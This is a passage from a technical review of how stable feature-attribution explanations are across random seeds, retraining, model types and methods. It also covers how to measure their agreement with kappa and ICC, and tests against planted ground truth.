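The size of the error varies greatly between datasets. On two smaller ones, of German loan applicants and diabetes patients, the leading feature differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues open with a German applicant to whom the model assigns a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration score highest in one run, while savings, current account status and credit history score highest in another. This applicant is an extreme case, because no feature stays in the top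 three in at least four of the five runs, whereas three features do for the median applicant. The case still shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable attribution. On Give Me Some Credit, several types of model had less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Removing the variation doesn't necessarily remove the error. When K-Means is used to replace the random rows with the centres of 100 clusters, the scores hardly change between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the top-three sets from K-Means differed from those computed with the whole training set, compared with 6% for random rows. Hwang and colleagues point out that the cluster centres define a different baseline, so the scores may be correct for that baseline. The top three would still usually be wrong for a user who wanted the whole training set as the baseline.

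Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two smaller datasets, retraining usually changed the scores more than new background rows did, probably because chance affects what a model learns more when the dataset is small. On the two larger datasets, new background rows changed the scores more. So an overseer who retrains a model on a large dataset and explains it with new background rows may mistake sampling error for a difference between the models.

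Error is harder to separate from real difference for the German applicants. Their 16 features have 65,536 subsets. The method tried only 1,024 of them, and the seed did not fully control which ones. Repeated runs on one fixed model can still measure the error from this sampling, and averaging the runs would reduce it.

### A new training seed

A method without sampling avoids this confusion because it always gives the same scores for the same model and text. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) used one such method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through the network, layer by layer, until every token has a share. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the training seed. The seed set the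 initial weights of the classification layers, the order of the training texts and which neurons training temporarily switched off.

The 200 models had accuracies between 93.1% and 96.6%. Bogaert and colleagues kept the 100 most accurate, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and compared their attributions on two short news texts. The correlation between models' attributions was 0.15 on one text and 0.42 on the other, where 1 means identical and 0 is expected from random scores. For a text about a political motion, the attributions for two of the models gave high scores to punctuation and conjunctions, while those for a third gave high scores to mentions of the parties, the government and the European Union. A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

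A later experiment reported much higher agreement, mostly because it measured agreement differently. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, compared each model's attribution with the average of the other models' attributions. The correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion pieces. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each model. If two models' attributions typically correlate at r, each correlates at about √r with the average of many others. A correlation of 0.65 with the average therefore corresponds to only about 0.42 between two models, and 0.45 corresponds to about 0.20.

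The models agreed even less when only each model's highest-scored token was compared, so an auditor who reads just the top word of an attribution relies on the part that retraining is most likely to change. The researchers also asked 42 people to classify the texts and highlight the words that had influenced them. Agreement among these people fell much less when only the most important words were compared.

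How much retraining changes attributions depends on what the model has to learn. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained models to classify ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". Across 100 models, each model's attributions matched the average of the others' almost perfectly, and nearly all the credit went to the name. This agreement is reassuring because the researchers had built the sentences so that only the name could matter.

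They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. An absent word can't receive a score under this method, yet the attributions for that class still correlated at about 0.7 with their average. Average scores tended to be highest for words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The models may have learned to check the place where the name usually stood, or the method may give higher scores to certain positions. Either way, a reader couldn't tell from these scores that the models were looking for "John".

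On real texts, the attributions were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics than for news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies, though the texts also differed in length and language. Equally accurate models can rely on different words when many words each carry part of the evidence, but they must all use the same word when it alone determines the answer.

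### Unreliable methods or different models

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from low agreement after retraining. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, blame the attribution methods. They fine-tuned wav2vec2, a speech model, with nine seeds to recognise speakers, their gender or the meaning of spoken commands. The models were at least 99% accurate. For each of the 36 pairs of models, they measured how much the top-scored fifth of a recording overlapped between the two attributions. Random scores would overlap by 20%. For most methods the overlap was below 60%, and for LIME it was often barely above chance.

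Agreement was much higher for spoken commands when the methods removed whole words instead of scoring tiny slices of sound. This fits the results for "John" and "James", since the meaning of a command depends on a few particular words. Removing whole words did not produce consistently high agreement for gender or speaker identity, where the evidence is spread across the whole recording.

The case against the methods assumes, as Shen and colleagues state, that models with the same starting point and similarly high accuracy use similar features. But they also suggest that agreement on gender and speaker identity was low because models may use redundant clues spread over the recording, which weakens that assumption. On recordings that at least one model got wrong, the kappa between the models' answers was 0.36 for gender and 0.68 for speaker identity, far below the near-perfect agreement on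 the full test sets, so the models were not interchangeable, though such recordings are rare. LIME also samples its inputs, so some of its disagreement may be noise from the method itself.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, had earlier blamed the models. They retrained image classifiers with different seeds, training orders and dropout rates. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two models an attribution came from, and defined consistency as:

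C = 1 − 2 · |accuracy of the simple classifier − 0.5|

Consistency ranges from 0%, when the classifier always succeeds, to 100%, when it can only guess. Networks that looked for fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays had a consistency of 33%, so the classifier identified the model about 83% of the time. Support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of model, reached 94% on images of handwritten digits. That is an easier task, but networks trained on the same digits scored between 0% and 22%, lower than the X-ray networks.

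The measure shows whether two models' attributions differ recognisably, but not by how much. If one model always gave a single pixel a slightly higher score, the classifier could identify it every time and consistency would be zero, even though the maps would look identical to a doctor. The contrast with SVMs is more informative. SVM training has a single best solution, so retraining produces almost the same model and almost the same attributions.

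Watson and colleagues also measured how accurately the scores predicted the effect of altering an image. This accuracy was only weakly related to consistency, and they argue that if the attributions are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the models. Shen and colleagues would dispute that the attributions are faithful. Watson and colleagues add that the middle layers of their retrained networks differed more than the final ones, but networks with different internal layers can still compute the same function.

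In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) provide better evidence that the models differ. They varied how much of CamemBERT could change during training. When they trained only the classification layers, the top seven words for a 51-word text came from a pool of just ten across all 100 models. When they trained the whole network, most words in the text reached the top seven for at least one model. The text and the attribution method were the same, so the additional variation came from letting training change more of each model. This doesn't prove that the scores correctly describe how the models differ.

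The experiment with human readers shows more directly that retrained models can be different functions even when their overall accuracy is close. On one opinion piece, 43 of the 100 models predicted "opinion" and 57 predicted "news".

Even when two models give identical outputs, a difference between their attributions could reflect either an error or a real difference between the models. Suppose "kill" and "tonight" always appear together in the training data for a safety filter. One training run could produce a filter that gives 2 points for "kill" and ignores "tonight", and another could produce the reverse. Both filters return 2 for a message with both words, but the correct attribution is entirely to "kill" in the first and entirely to "tonight" in the second.

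Deleting words can reveal whether such a difference is real. Deleting "kill" lowers the first filter's output by 2 and doesn't change the second's, while deleting "tonight" lowers only the second's, also by 2. More generally, an overseer can take the top words from each model's attribution and delete each set in turn from both models' inputs. If each model reacts more strongly to losing its own top words, the attributions reflect a real difference between the models. If the two models react alike, the difference in scores could come from error or from interactions between words. This comparison would have made the retraining studies much more informative, because low agreement between two models' attributions can result from a bad method or from a good method applied to two different models.

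### A different kind of model

Models of different kinds can differ even more, because some can represent relationships that others can't. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares four models built from decision trees, including XGBoost, with a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets. It includes only the cases that all five models labeled the same way, an average of 68.3%. Of 93,510 comparisons between two models' SHAP scores, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

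A smaller comparison in the same study added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree model and neural network | 0.51 | 48.8% |

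The study gives a convincing reason why linear and tree models should differ. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score doesn't depend on the other features. A tree model can learn that education raises income more for people with long experience, so its score for education also depends on experience. The study argues that when the true relationship contains an interaction like this, more data won't remove the difference. Correct attributions should then differ, because the models have learned different functions.

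Agreement on labels does little to rule out a real difference between the models. Two models can both label a defendant high-risk when one gives a probability of 51% and the other 99%. SHAP also runs each model on mixtures of the defendant's data and other people's, and nobody checked whether the models gave the same labels to those mixtures. The two attributions can therefore disagree even if each is right about its own model.

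The title nevertheless overstates what the data show. As a control, XGBoost was trained with different seeds, giving a correlation of exactly 1.000, which the paper presents as proof that training randomness explains none of the disagreement. But XGBoost doesn't sample data or features by default, so a new seed would produce the same model. The table shows that two neural networks of the same kind disagree almost as often as a linear model and a tree model do.

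The choice of method may also explain part of the gap. The study used an exact, tree-specific version of SHAP on the tree models and Kernel SHAP on the logistic regression. Sampling noise was small, but the two versions may treat absent features differently. When the study applied LIME to every model on five datasets, the difference between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The study attributes this drop to LIME's linear approximation, which makes the models look more alike. That explanation and the mismatch between SHAP versions are both plausible, and testing one version of SHAP on all the models would help separate them.

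### Scoring agreement between models

The study turns these comparisons into an Explanation Reliability Score for each case:

R(x) = the average rank correlation between attributions over all pairs of models

A score above 0.7 counts as reliable and one below 0.5 as unreliable. To test the score, the study calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of the high-scoring cases and 34.1% of the low-scoring ones. The study used the same datasets to set the thresholds and run the test, so the score may do worse on other data, as the study acknowledges.

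This makes the score useful for predicting whether another model would give a similar explanation. A bank choosing among several models could use it to find applicants whose stated reasons for refusal would depend on that choice. The score doesn't measure whether the explanation of the chosen model is correct. In the example of the two filters, the correct attributions disagree completely. Adding a third filter that also used "kill" would raise the average agreement without changing how the other two work.

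The score also depends on which models are on the panel. With four tree models and one logistic regression, the study's averages give an expected score of 0.57. Removing the logistic regression raises it to 0.68, although the remaining models' scores don't change. Someone could therefore make an explanation look reliable by choosing a panel of similar models.

Which model has the most stable explanations can depend on the attribution method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper for ICML 2026, compares three networks that classify chest X-rays almost perfectly. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps, with an overlap of 0.777. With Grad-CAM++, its score was 17.3% lower and DenseNet201 ranked first. A regulator who required stable explanations could therefore approve different networks depending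 on which method the developer used.

According to the position paper, researchers should either test stability with several kinds of method or limit their stability claim to the kind they used. Limiting the claim is safer, because different methods can produce matching stability results for the same bad reasons that they produce matching scores.

### What a reference model can tell an overseer

Suppose an overseer rejects an attribution as faulty whenever its rank correlation with a logistic regression's attribution is below 0.5. In the study of 24 datasets, the overseer would reject the tree model's attribution in 55.6% of the comparisons between a tree model and the logistic regression, even though the tree models' SHAP scores had no sampling error. The overseer would reject these scores because they differ from another model's, without checking them against the model they describe.

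Agreement with a reference model is also weak evidence that an attribution is right. If the method ranks prior convictions first for both models, the overseen model may rely on them, or the method may favour that feature in both cases. The match is more informative if the overseer has independent evidence that the two models behave alike on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. But collecting that evidence means running the overseen model on altered inputs, which tests its dependence on prior convictions more directly than comparing it with the reference model does.

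A reference model can still suggest what to test. The study covered 200 people in a census dataset for whom XGBoost and a logistic regression predicted the same income class. XGBoost's top features were usually marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor who saw only the logistic regression's scores might conclude that XGBoost uses sex, while one who saw only XGBoost's scores might conclude that it doesn't, even though the family relationship column contains values that indicate sex, such as "husband" and "wife". The auditor should therefore change the sex column in XGBoost's input, then change sex and family relationship together, and see whether its predictions change.

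## What kappa and ICC can say about attributions

Two attributions that share four of their top five features overlap by 80%, but chance may explain much of that overlap if there are few features. Two random lists of five would share 3.6 columns on average in a table with seven columns, but would rarely share even one token out of 1,000. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. ICC uses the scores themselves, comparing how much they vary between features with how much they vary between methods or seeds.

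### Kappa for lists of top features

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same cases into categories:

kappa = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show how much correcting for chance can matter. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But both passed nearly every dog, so chance alone would produce 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the 53 agreements so that passes and failures were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77, with agreement still at 88%.

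For attributions, the cases are features, and the two categories are "in the top k" and "not in the top k". Suppose two methods each mark k of n features and have a top-k overlap of a. Let q stand for k/n. Each method marks k(1 − a) features that the other doesn't, so the share of features on which they agree is:

p_o = 1 − 2q(1 − a)

By chance, both methods would mark a given feature with probability q², and neither would mark it with probability (1 − q)²:

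p_e = q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q)

The numerator of kappa is therefore 2q(a − q) and the denominator is 2q(1 − q). Cancelling 2q leaves:

kappa = (a − k/n)/(1 − k/n)

So kappa is the top-k overlap rescaled, with 0 for the overlap expected by chance and 1 for identical lists. Researchers who select genes call this quantity Kuncheva's index. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives it as (rn − k²)/(k(n − k)), where r is the number of shared features. This becomes the formula above when r = ak.

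The first two rows of this table use the list lengths from the experiments on COMPAS and on news text:

| Features marked | Overlap | Overlap by chance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 columns | 0.80 | 0.71 | 71.4% | 0.30 |
| 11 of 44 words | 0.61 | 0.25 | 80.5% | 0.48 |
| 10 of 1,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.49 |

The case with the highest overlap has the lowest kappa. For the long text, raw agreement is even more misleading than overlap, because neither method marked 985 of the 990 tokens on which they agree. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several measures of agreement on all 16,384 possible pairs of feature sets from seven features. The only measure that did not correct for chance behaved very differently from the others.

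Kappa is too coarse for comparing two short lists for a single defendant. If each method picks five of seven columns, the lists can share only three, four or five, so kappa can only be −0.40, 0.30 or 1.00. Swapping one column in one of two identical lists lowers kappa from 1.00 to 0.30. An auditor can average kappa over many defendants, but shouldn't rely much on its value for one of them.

Kappa's maximum is also below 1 when the methods mark different numbers of features, as they do under the peak rule of Kamp and colleagues. If one method marks 4 of 44 words and the other marks 8, including the same 4, kappa is only 0.62. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting this maximum alongside kappa. For the dogs' left eyes the maximum was 0.41, so part of the low kappa came from one examiner failing more dogs than the other.

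Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two methods or models, and *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) sets it out for a group of fine-tuned models. When every rater marks k features, it reduces to the formula above with a replaced by the average overlap over all pairs. Shen and colleagues reported the average overlap between the top fifths of their speech recordings without correcting for chance. Their figure of 60%, which most methods failed to reach, corresponds to a kappa of 0.50.

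### ICC for the scores themselves

Marking the top k features discards the size of the scores. ICC keeps it. It needs a table with a row for each thing rated and a column for each rater. For attributions, the rows could be the words of a message and the columns could be methods or seeds. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe each entry as a sum:

score = overall mean + row effect + column effect + noise

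The row effect is what distinguishes one word from another. The column effect is a constant that one rater adds to every score. If R, C and E are the variances of the row effects, the column effects and the noise, the two most common forms are:

ICC(2,1) = R/(R + C + E)

ICC(3,1) = R/(R + E)

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, so it counts a constant gap between raters as error. ICC(3,1) measures consistency, so a constant gap doesn't lower it. If one run scores every word 0.2 higher than another, ICC(3,1) is 1 and ICC(2,1) is lower. An overseer who flags every word above a fixed score needs ICC(2,1), while one who only reads the highest-scored words can use ICC(3,1).

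In the ICC labels, 2 means that the raters are sampled from a larger population, and 3 means that they are the only raters of interest (Koo and Li, 2016, *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*). This choice affects how far the result generalises. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, argue that researchers should rarely, if ever, treat raters as the only ones of interest. That is good advice for seeds, which are a random sample. It fits attribution methods badly, because nobody draws LIME and SHAP at random from a population of methods, and we can infer little about a third method from their agreement.

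Both forms describe a single rater. The averaged forms describe the mean of m raters, which divides the unwanted variance by m:

ICC(2,m) = R/(R + (C + E)/m)

ICC(3,m) = R/(R + E/m)

Suppose the ICC for a single seed is 0.3, so that 30% of the variance comes from the words and 70% from everything else. Averaging ten seeds reduces the 70% to 7% of the original variance, so the ICC rises to 30/37, or 0.81. With 21 seeds it reaches 0.90. If the single-seed ICC is above zero, averaging enough seeds can raise the ICC to any target below 1.

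Koo and Li's rule is to choose the ICC form that matches how people will take the measurement in practice. If the ten seeds are explainer seeds and the overseer averages ten runs for every message, 0.81 is the right figure. If they are training seeds, the overseer usually has only one deployed model. The 0.81 is then the reliability of an average over ten models, while the deployed model's attribution has a reliability of 0.3. Similarly, in the simulations in *The Attribution Impossibility*, the averaged attribution became stable at about 25 models, but rankings from single models remained unstable when features were strongly correlated.

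### Scales, fixed sums and pooled inputs

ICC treats the methods' scores as measurements in the same unit, which attributions often are not. For the message about the Python process, the first method gave "kill", "process", "Python" and "How" scores of 3.0, −1.0, −0.5 and 0, and the second gave them 2.0, 0.5, −1.2 and 0.2. The ICC(3,1) is 0.75. If the second method used a unit a tenth of the size, its scores would be ten times larger and the ICC would fall to 0.21. The ordinary correlation would stay at 0.78, since it doesn't depend on units. The ICC falls because its model allows a rater to add a constant to every score but not to multiply every score by a constant.

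Researchers can solve this by standardising each attribution (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). With two methods, ICC(3,1) then equals the ordinary correlation. But standardising removes any disagreement about absolute amounts. If one method attributes a 3-point rise in the filter's score to "kill" and another attributes a rise of 0.3, their ICC can still be 1.

Fixed sums cause a less obvious problem. Complete methods with the same baseline must distribute the same total, which is 1.5 in this example, so their average score per word is identical and no column effect can appear. The usual formulas estimate ICC from mean squares, which are measures of the variation between rows (MSR), between columns (MSC) and in the noise (MSE). For n rows and m columns:

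ICC(3,1) = (MSR − MSE)/(MSR + (m − 1)·MSE)

ICC(2,1) = (MSR − MSE)/(MSR + (m − 1)·MSE + (m/n)·(MSC − MSE))

For the two attributions, MSR is 4.32, MSE is 0.63 and MSC is zero. ICC(2,1) is therefore 0.80, higher than the ICC(3,1) of 0.75. Absolute agreement is the stricter standard, and Koo and Li note that it generally gives the lower figure. The order reverses here only because the sum is fixed. The fixed sum also violates the assumption that errors are independent, since a method that gives "kill" one point too many has to take a point away from the other words.

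One word can also account for all the agreement. Without "kill", the ICC(3,1) of the remaining three words is −0.14, so the high value for the whole message shows only that both methods score "kill" far above the rest.

Pooling scores from many inputs can hide disagreement in the same way. Suppose two methods explain a lender's decisions, and both give income a score of about 10 and postcode about 1. Each feature's scores vary across applicants with a standard deviation of 1, but this variation is unrelated between the two methods. If we pool all the scores, nearly all the variance comes from the gap between income and postcode, and the ICC is 0.95. For income alone, the ICC is zero. The methods agree that income matters more than postcode, but not on which applicants' decisions income affected most.

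Averages over a test set have a similar weakness. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured it on a related kind of explanation, in which one language model describes in words what an internal unit of another model responds to. A score shows how well the description predicts which texts activate the unit. For the small model Pythia-160M, the mean score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the ICC of the individual units' scores was only 0.15. The researchers acknowledge that some units may really suit one collection better than another, but the ICC was also poor between two similar collections of web text.

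### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually interpret kappa with a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, a kappa below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients, with a kappa of about 0.21, on the border between slight and fair.

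The usual source for interpreting ICC values is Koo and Li, who call values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They wrote for clinical researchers and suggested these labels for studies with at least 30 varied cases and three raters. They also say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

Other fields use other thresholds. A value of 0.45 is moderate for Landis and Koch and poor for Koo and Li. It is above the minimum of 0.40 that *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites for expert ratings, but below the 0.5 that Kuncheva proposed for a highly stable selection of features. It is half the 0.9 that *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives as the typical minimum for repeats of the same measurement. These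 thresholds apply to different statistics, but people often quote the labels as if they meant the same thing.

Even on a single scale, the label can depend on which version of kappa is used. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, had a second person re-rate the readiness of seven proposals for governing AI. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one point on the other two. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74 (substantial), while ordinary kappa was 0.53 (moderate). Ansari had chosen the weighted version in advance and reported both, but ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers who want to defend a procedure can search for the coefficient that makes it look best.

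None of these scales was designed for deciding whether an attribution is safe to act on. Suppose two methods each mark 10 of 100 features in a lending model and share nine. Kappa is 0.89, which counts as almost perfect. But if only one method marks the applicant's race, they disagree about the one thing the auditor wanted to know. By contrast, a kappa of 0.3 may be good enough for choosing which words to delete in a removal test, because the test will expose bad choices and they do little harm. Liljequist and colleagues likewise say that whether an ICC is adequate depends on its intended use.

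A fixed ICC cut-off would also favour easy inputs. If the noise in a method's scores has a variance of 1, its ICC is 0.90 on texts where the words' true scores have a variance of 9 and 0.50 on texts where they have a variance of 1, even though the method is equally precise on both. It would pass on texts where one word dominates but fail on texts where many words share the evidence, such as opinion pieces.

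A low value doesn't prove that the scores are noisy either. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that language models had written to fictional people with mental health problems. The ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on what they were rating. But their ratings differed in consistent directions, and in interviews each psychiatrist described a coherent approach, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged. Jafari and colleagues call the averages of such ratings "arithmetic compromises". Averaging attributions can produce the same kind of compromise. In the three-word filter, occlusion gave "kill" 0 and the Shapley value was 0.5. Their average of 0.25 is neither the effect of deleting the word nor its share of the total.

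### Low agreement limits accuracy, but high agreement guarantees nothing

Suppose a model depends on exactly k features and two methods each try to find them. Call a method's accuracy the share of these true features that it marks. If the two methods have a top-k overlap of a, then:

average accuracy of the two methods ≤ (1 + a)/2

The limit follows from adding the number of true features that each method finds. A feature that both find counts twice in this total, so the total equals the number found by at least one method plus the number found by both. The first number is at most k, because at most k true features exist. The second is at most ak, because the methods share only ak features. The total is therefore at most k + ak, and dividing by 2k gives the limit.

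| Overlap | Highest possible average accuracy | Lowest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

The last column assumes that enough other features exist to fill both lists. Low agreement proves that at least one method is wrong, even if we don't know the true features. But it limits only the average accuracy of the two methods, so one of them may still be perfect. With an overlap of 0.2, one method could find all the true features and the other a fifth of them. Methods that agree perfectly can have any level of accuracy.

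The limit is tighter with many methods. If they find 60% of the true features on average, two chosen at random must share, on average, at least 0.6², or 36%, of their lists. The average accuracy therefore can't exceed about √a, where a is now the average overlap. If the average overlap is 0.2, the average accuracy can be at most about 45%, compared with 60% for two methods.

These limits hold only if all the methods are meant to identify the same features. Nguyen's two lists of top five tokens, one with credit for earlier words of the answer and one without, had an average overlap of 0.56. The formula would limit their average accuracy to 78%, but each list could be completely correct because the two measure different things. Attributions for retrained models can also differ and still be correct if the models have learned to rely on different words.

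Classical test theory, the branch of statistics behind ICC, contains a similar limit for scores. It treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, so reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Suppose the overseer wants to know Y, such as the effect of deleting each word, and measures validity as the correlation between X and Y. If the error is unrelated to both T and Y, then:

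validity = correlation(T, Y) · √reliability ≤ √reliability

A reliability of 0.3 limits validity to 0.55, and 0.81 limits it to 0.90. When reliability is 1, the limit is 1, and validity depends entirely on how well T matches Y. The name "true score" is misleading here because Ten Hove and colleagues define it as the score expected over independent repetitions, which includes any error common to all of them. If repeated LIME runs at one bandwidth converge on a negative score for "came", that is the true score at that bandwidth, regardless of how the model used the word.

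Sampling noise from explainer seeds fits these assumptions fairly well. If two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same model correlate at 0.3, a single run can't correlate with the deletion effects at more than about 0.55. Disagreement between methods fits less well, because methods can share errors. Shared errors count as part of T, which raises the estimated reliability and makes the limit too high. Disagreement between training seeds doesn't fit at all, because each model has its own Y. For instance, the correct attributions for the filter that relies on "kill" and the one that relies on "tonight" correlate at −1.

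Li, Jin and colleagues use reliability within these limits. They first discarded four automatic measures of how faithful or readable an explanation is, because those four gave inconsistent results. They then checked the validity of the rest separately, for instance by comparing the readability measures with human judgements. Kappa can be used in both steps because, as *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* points out, it can compare a rater with a gold standard as well as with another rater. An overseer who has a known-answer test can therefore calculate kappa between an attribution's top features and the features known to matter.

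### What to report

A paper that reports kappa should state k, n, any weights and whether the ranking ignores the signs of the scores. For ICC, it should state the form, such as ICC(2,1), what the rows and columns were, and whether the researchers standardised the scores. It should also give the number of raters, because the published code for the reliability score in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* returns a perfect 1.0 when it receives an attribution from only one model.

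Readers also need to know what changed between the raters. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, the score that had an ICC of 0.15 across collections of text had an ICC of 0.82 when only the wording of the descriptions changed. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to the kind of change it was measured under. Researchers should change one thing at a time if they can. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when each training seed came with its own split of the data, compared with 23% when the data stayed fixed.

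The random baseline should account for which features each method tends to mark regardless of the input, as well as how many it marks. Kappa assumes that a method choosing at random is equally likely to mark any feature. If two methods always mark the first five tokens of a text, kappa is 1 for every text, although neither list depends on the words. An evaluator can detect this by comparing one method's list for a text with the other's list for a different text of the same length, because the agreement will be just as high. Tabular data needs the same check, since two methods may tend to mark the same columns for every applicant.

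An interval shows how much the result could change with another sample. Koo and Li advise readers to apply labels such as "moderate" to the whole 95% interval. Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, report one ICC of 0.30 with an interval from −0.13 to 0.65, which is compatible with anything from no reliability to moderate reliability. For Fleiss' kappa, *Large sample variance of fleiss generalized kappa* warns that a widely used standard error formula is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero, so it shouldn't be used to build an interval.

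The interval will also be too narrow if we treat related ratings as independent. Kowalska and colleagues give the example of two eyes from the same dog. Attributions for words in the same message are also related, because the words share a context and their attributions often add up to a fixed total. A simple remedy is to draw whole messages at random with replacement, recalculate the statistic, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies.

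Finally, researchers should publish the values for individual inputs, or at least their distribution. An average kappa of 0.5 could mean that two methods agree moderately on every message, or perfectly on half and no better than chance on the other half. In the second case, the overseer can look for what distinguishes the two groups. Researchers should do the same for the tests used to judge attributions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) treats each image as a rater that ranks the attribution methods by their scores on a faithfulness test, then calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, for these rankings. If alpha is near zero, the method with the best average may do badly on the next image.

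For the safety filter, a complete report might read as follows (the numbers are invented): "We calculated ICC(3,1) between single runs of Kernel SHAP separately for each of 500 messages, with words as rows and three explainer seeds as columns. We did not standardise the scores. The mean ICC was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.75 from resampling messages. When we shuffled the words' scores within each run, the mean was 0.00. One message in ten had an ICC below 0.35."

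## Whether agreement goes with correctness

To test whether methods that agree are also correct, researchers need cases where they know the right features in advance. They make such cases by planting the evidence themselves. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this by modifying existing datasets.

### A password hidden in irrelevant text

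Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, adapted a test of whether language models can find one fact in a long text. They take unrelated prose, such as an essay about taking earplugs to an island, and insert a sentence giving "Yin" as the password to a place called Hagazin. The prompt ends by asking for the password. Once the model has answered correctly, each method scores every token for its contribution to the answer "Yin". The measure is:

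hit ratio = score given to the instructions, the secret message and the question / total score

They tested seven existing methods on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023. The table gives their results for six of these and for their own method, ABO. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, show the average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one.

| Method | Basis of the score | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant/irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant/irrelevant, 4,000 tokens |
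|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | None | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | Gradient and token embedding | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| TDD | Shifts in the predicted next token | 15.6% | 3.4% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | Sampled Shapley values | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AtMan | Effect of altering attention to a token | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
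| AT2 | Attention, weighted by learned coefficients | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| ABO | Learned changes to attention | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Even in the shortest prompts, the existing methods gave over half of their total score to irrelevant text. In prompts longer than 2,000 tokens, several methods came close to the result of scoring all the text equally. Results were similar on two other models, where no existing method had a hit ratio above 6% at 10,000 tokens.

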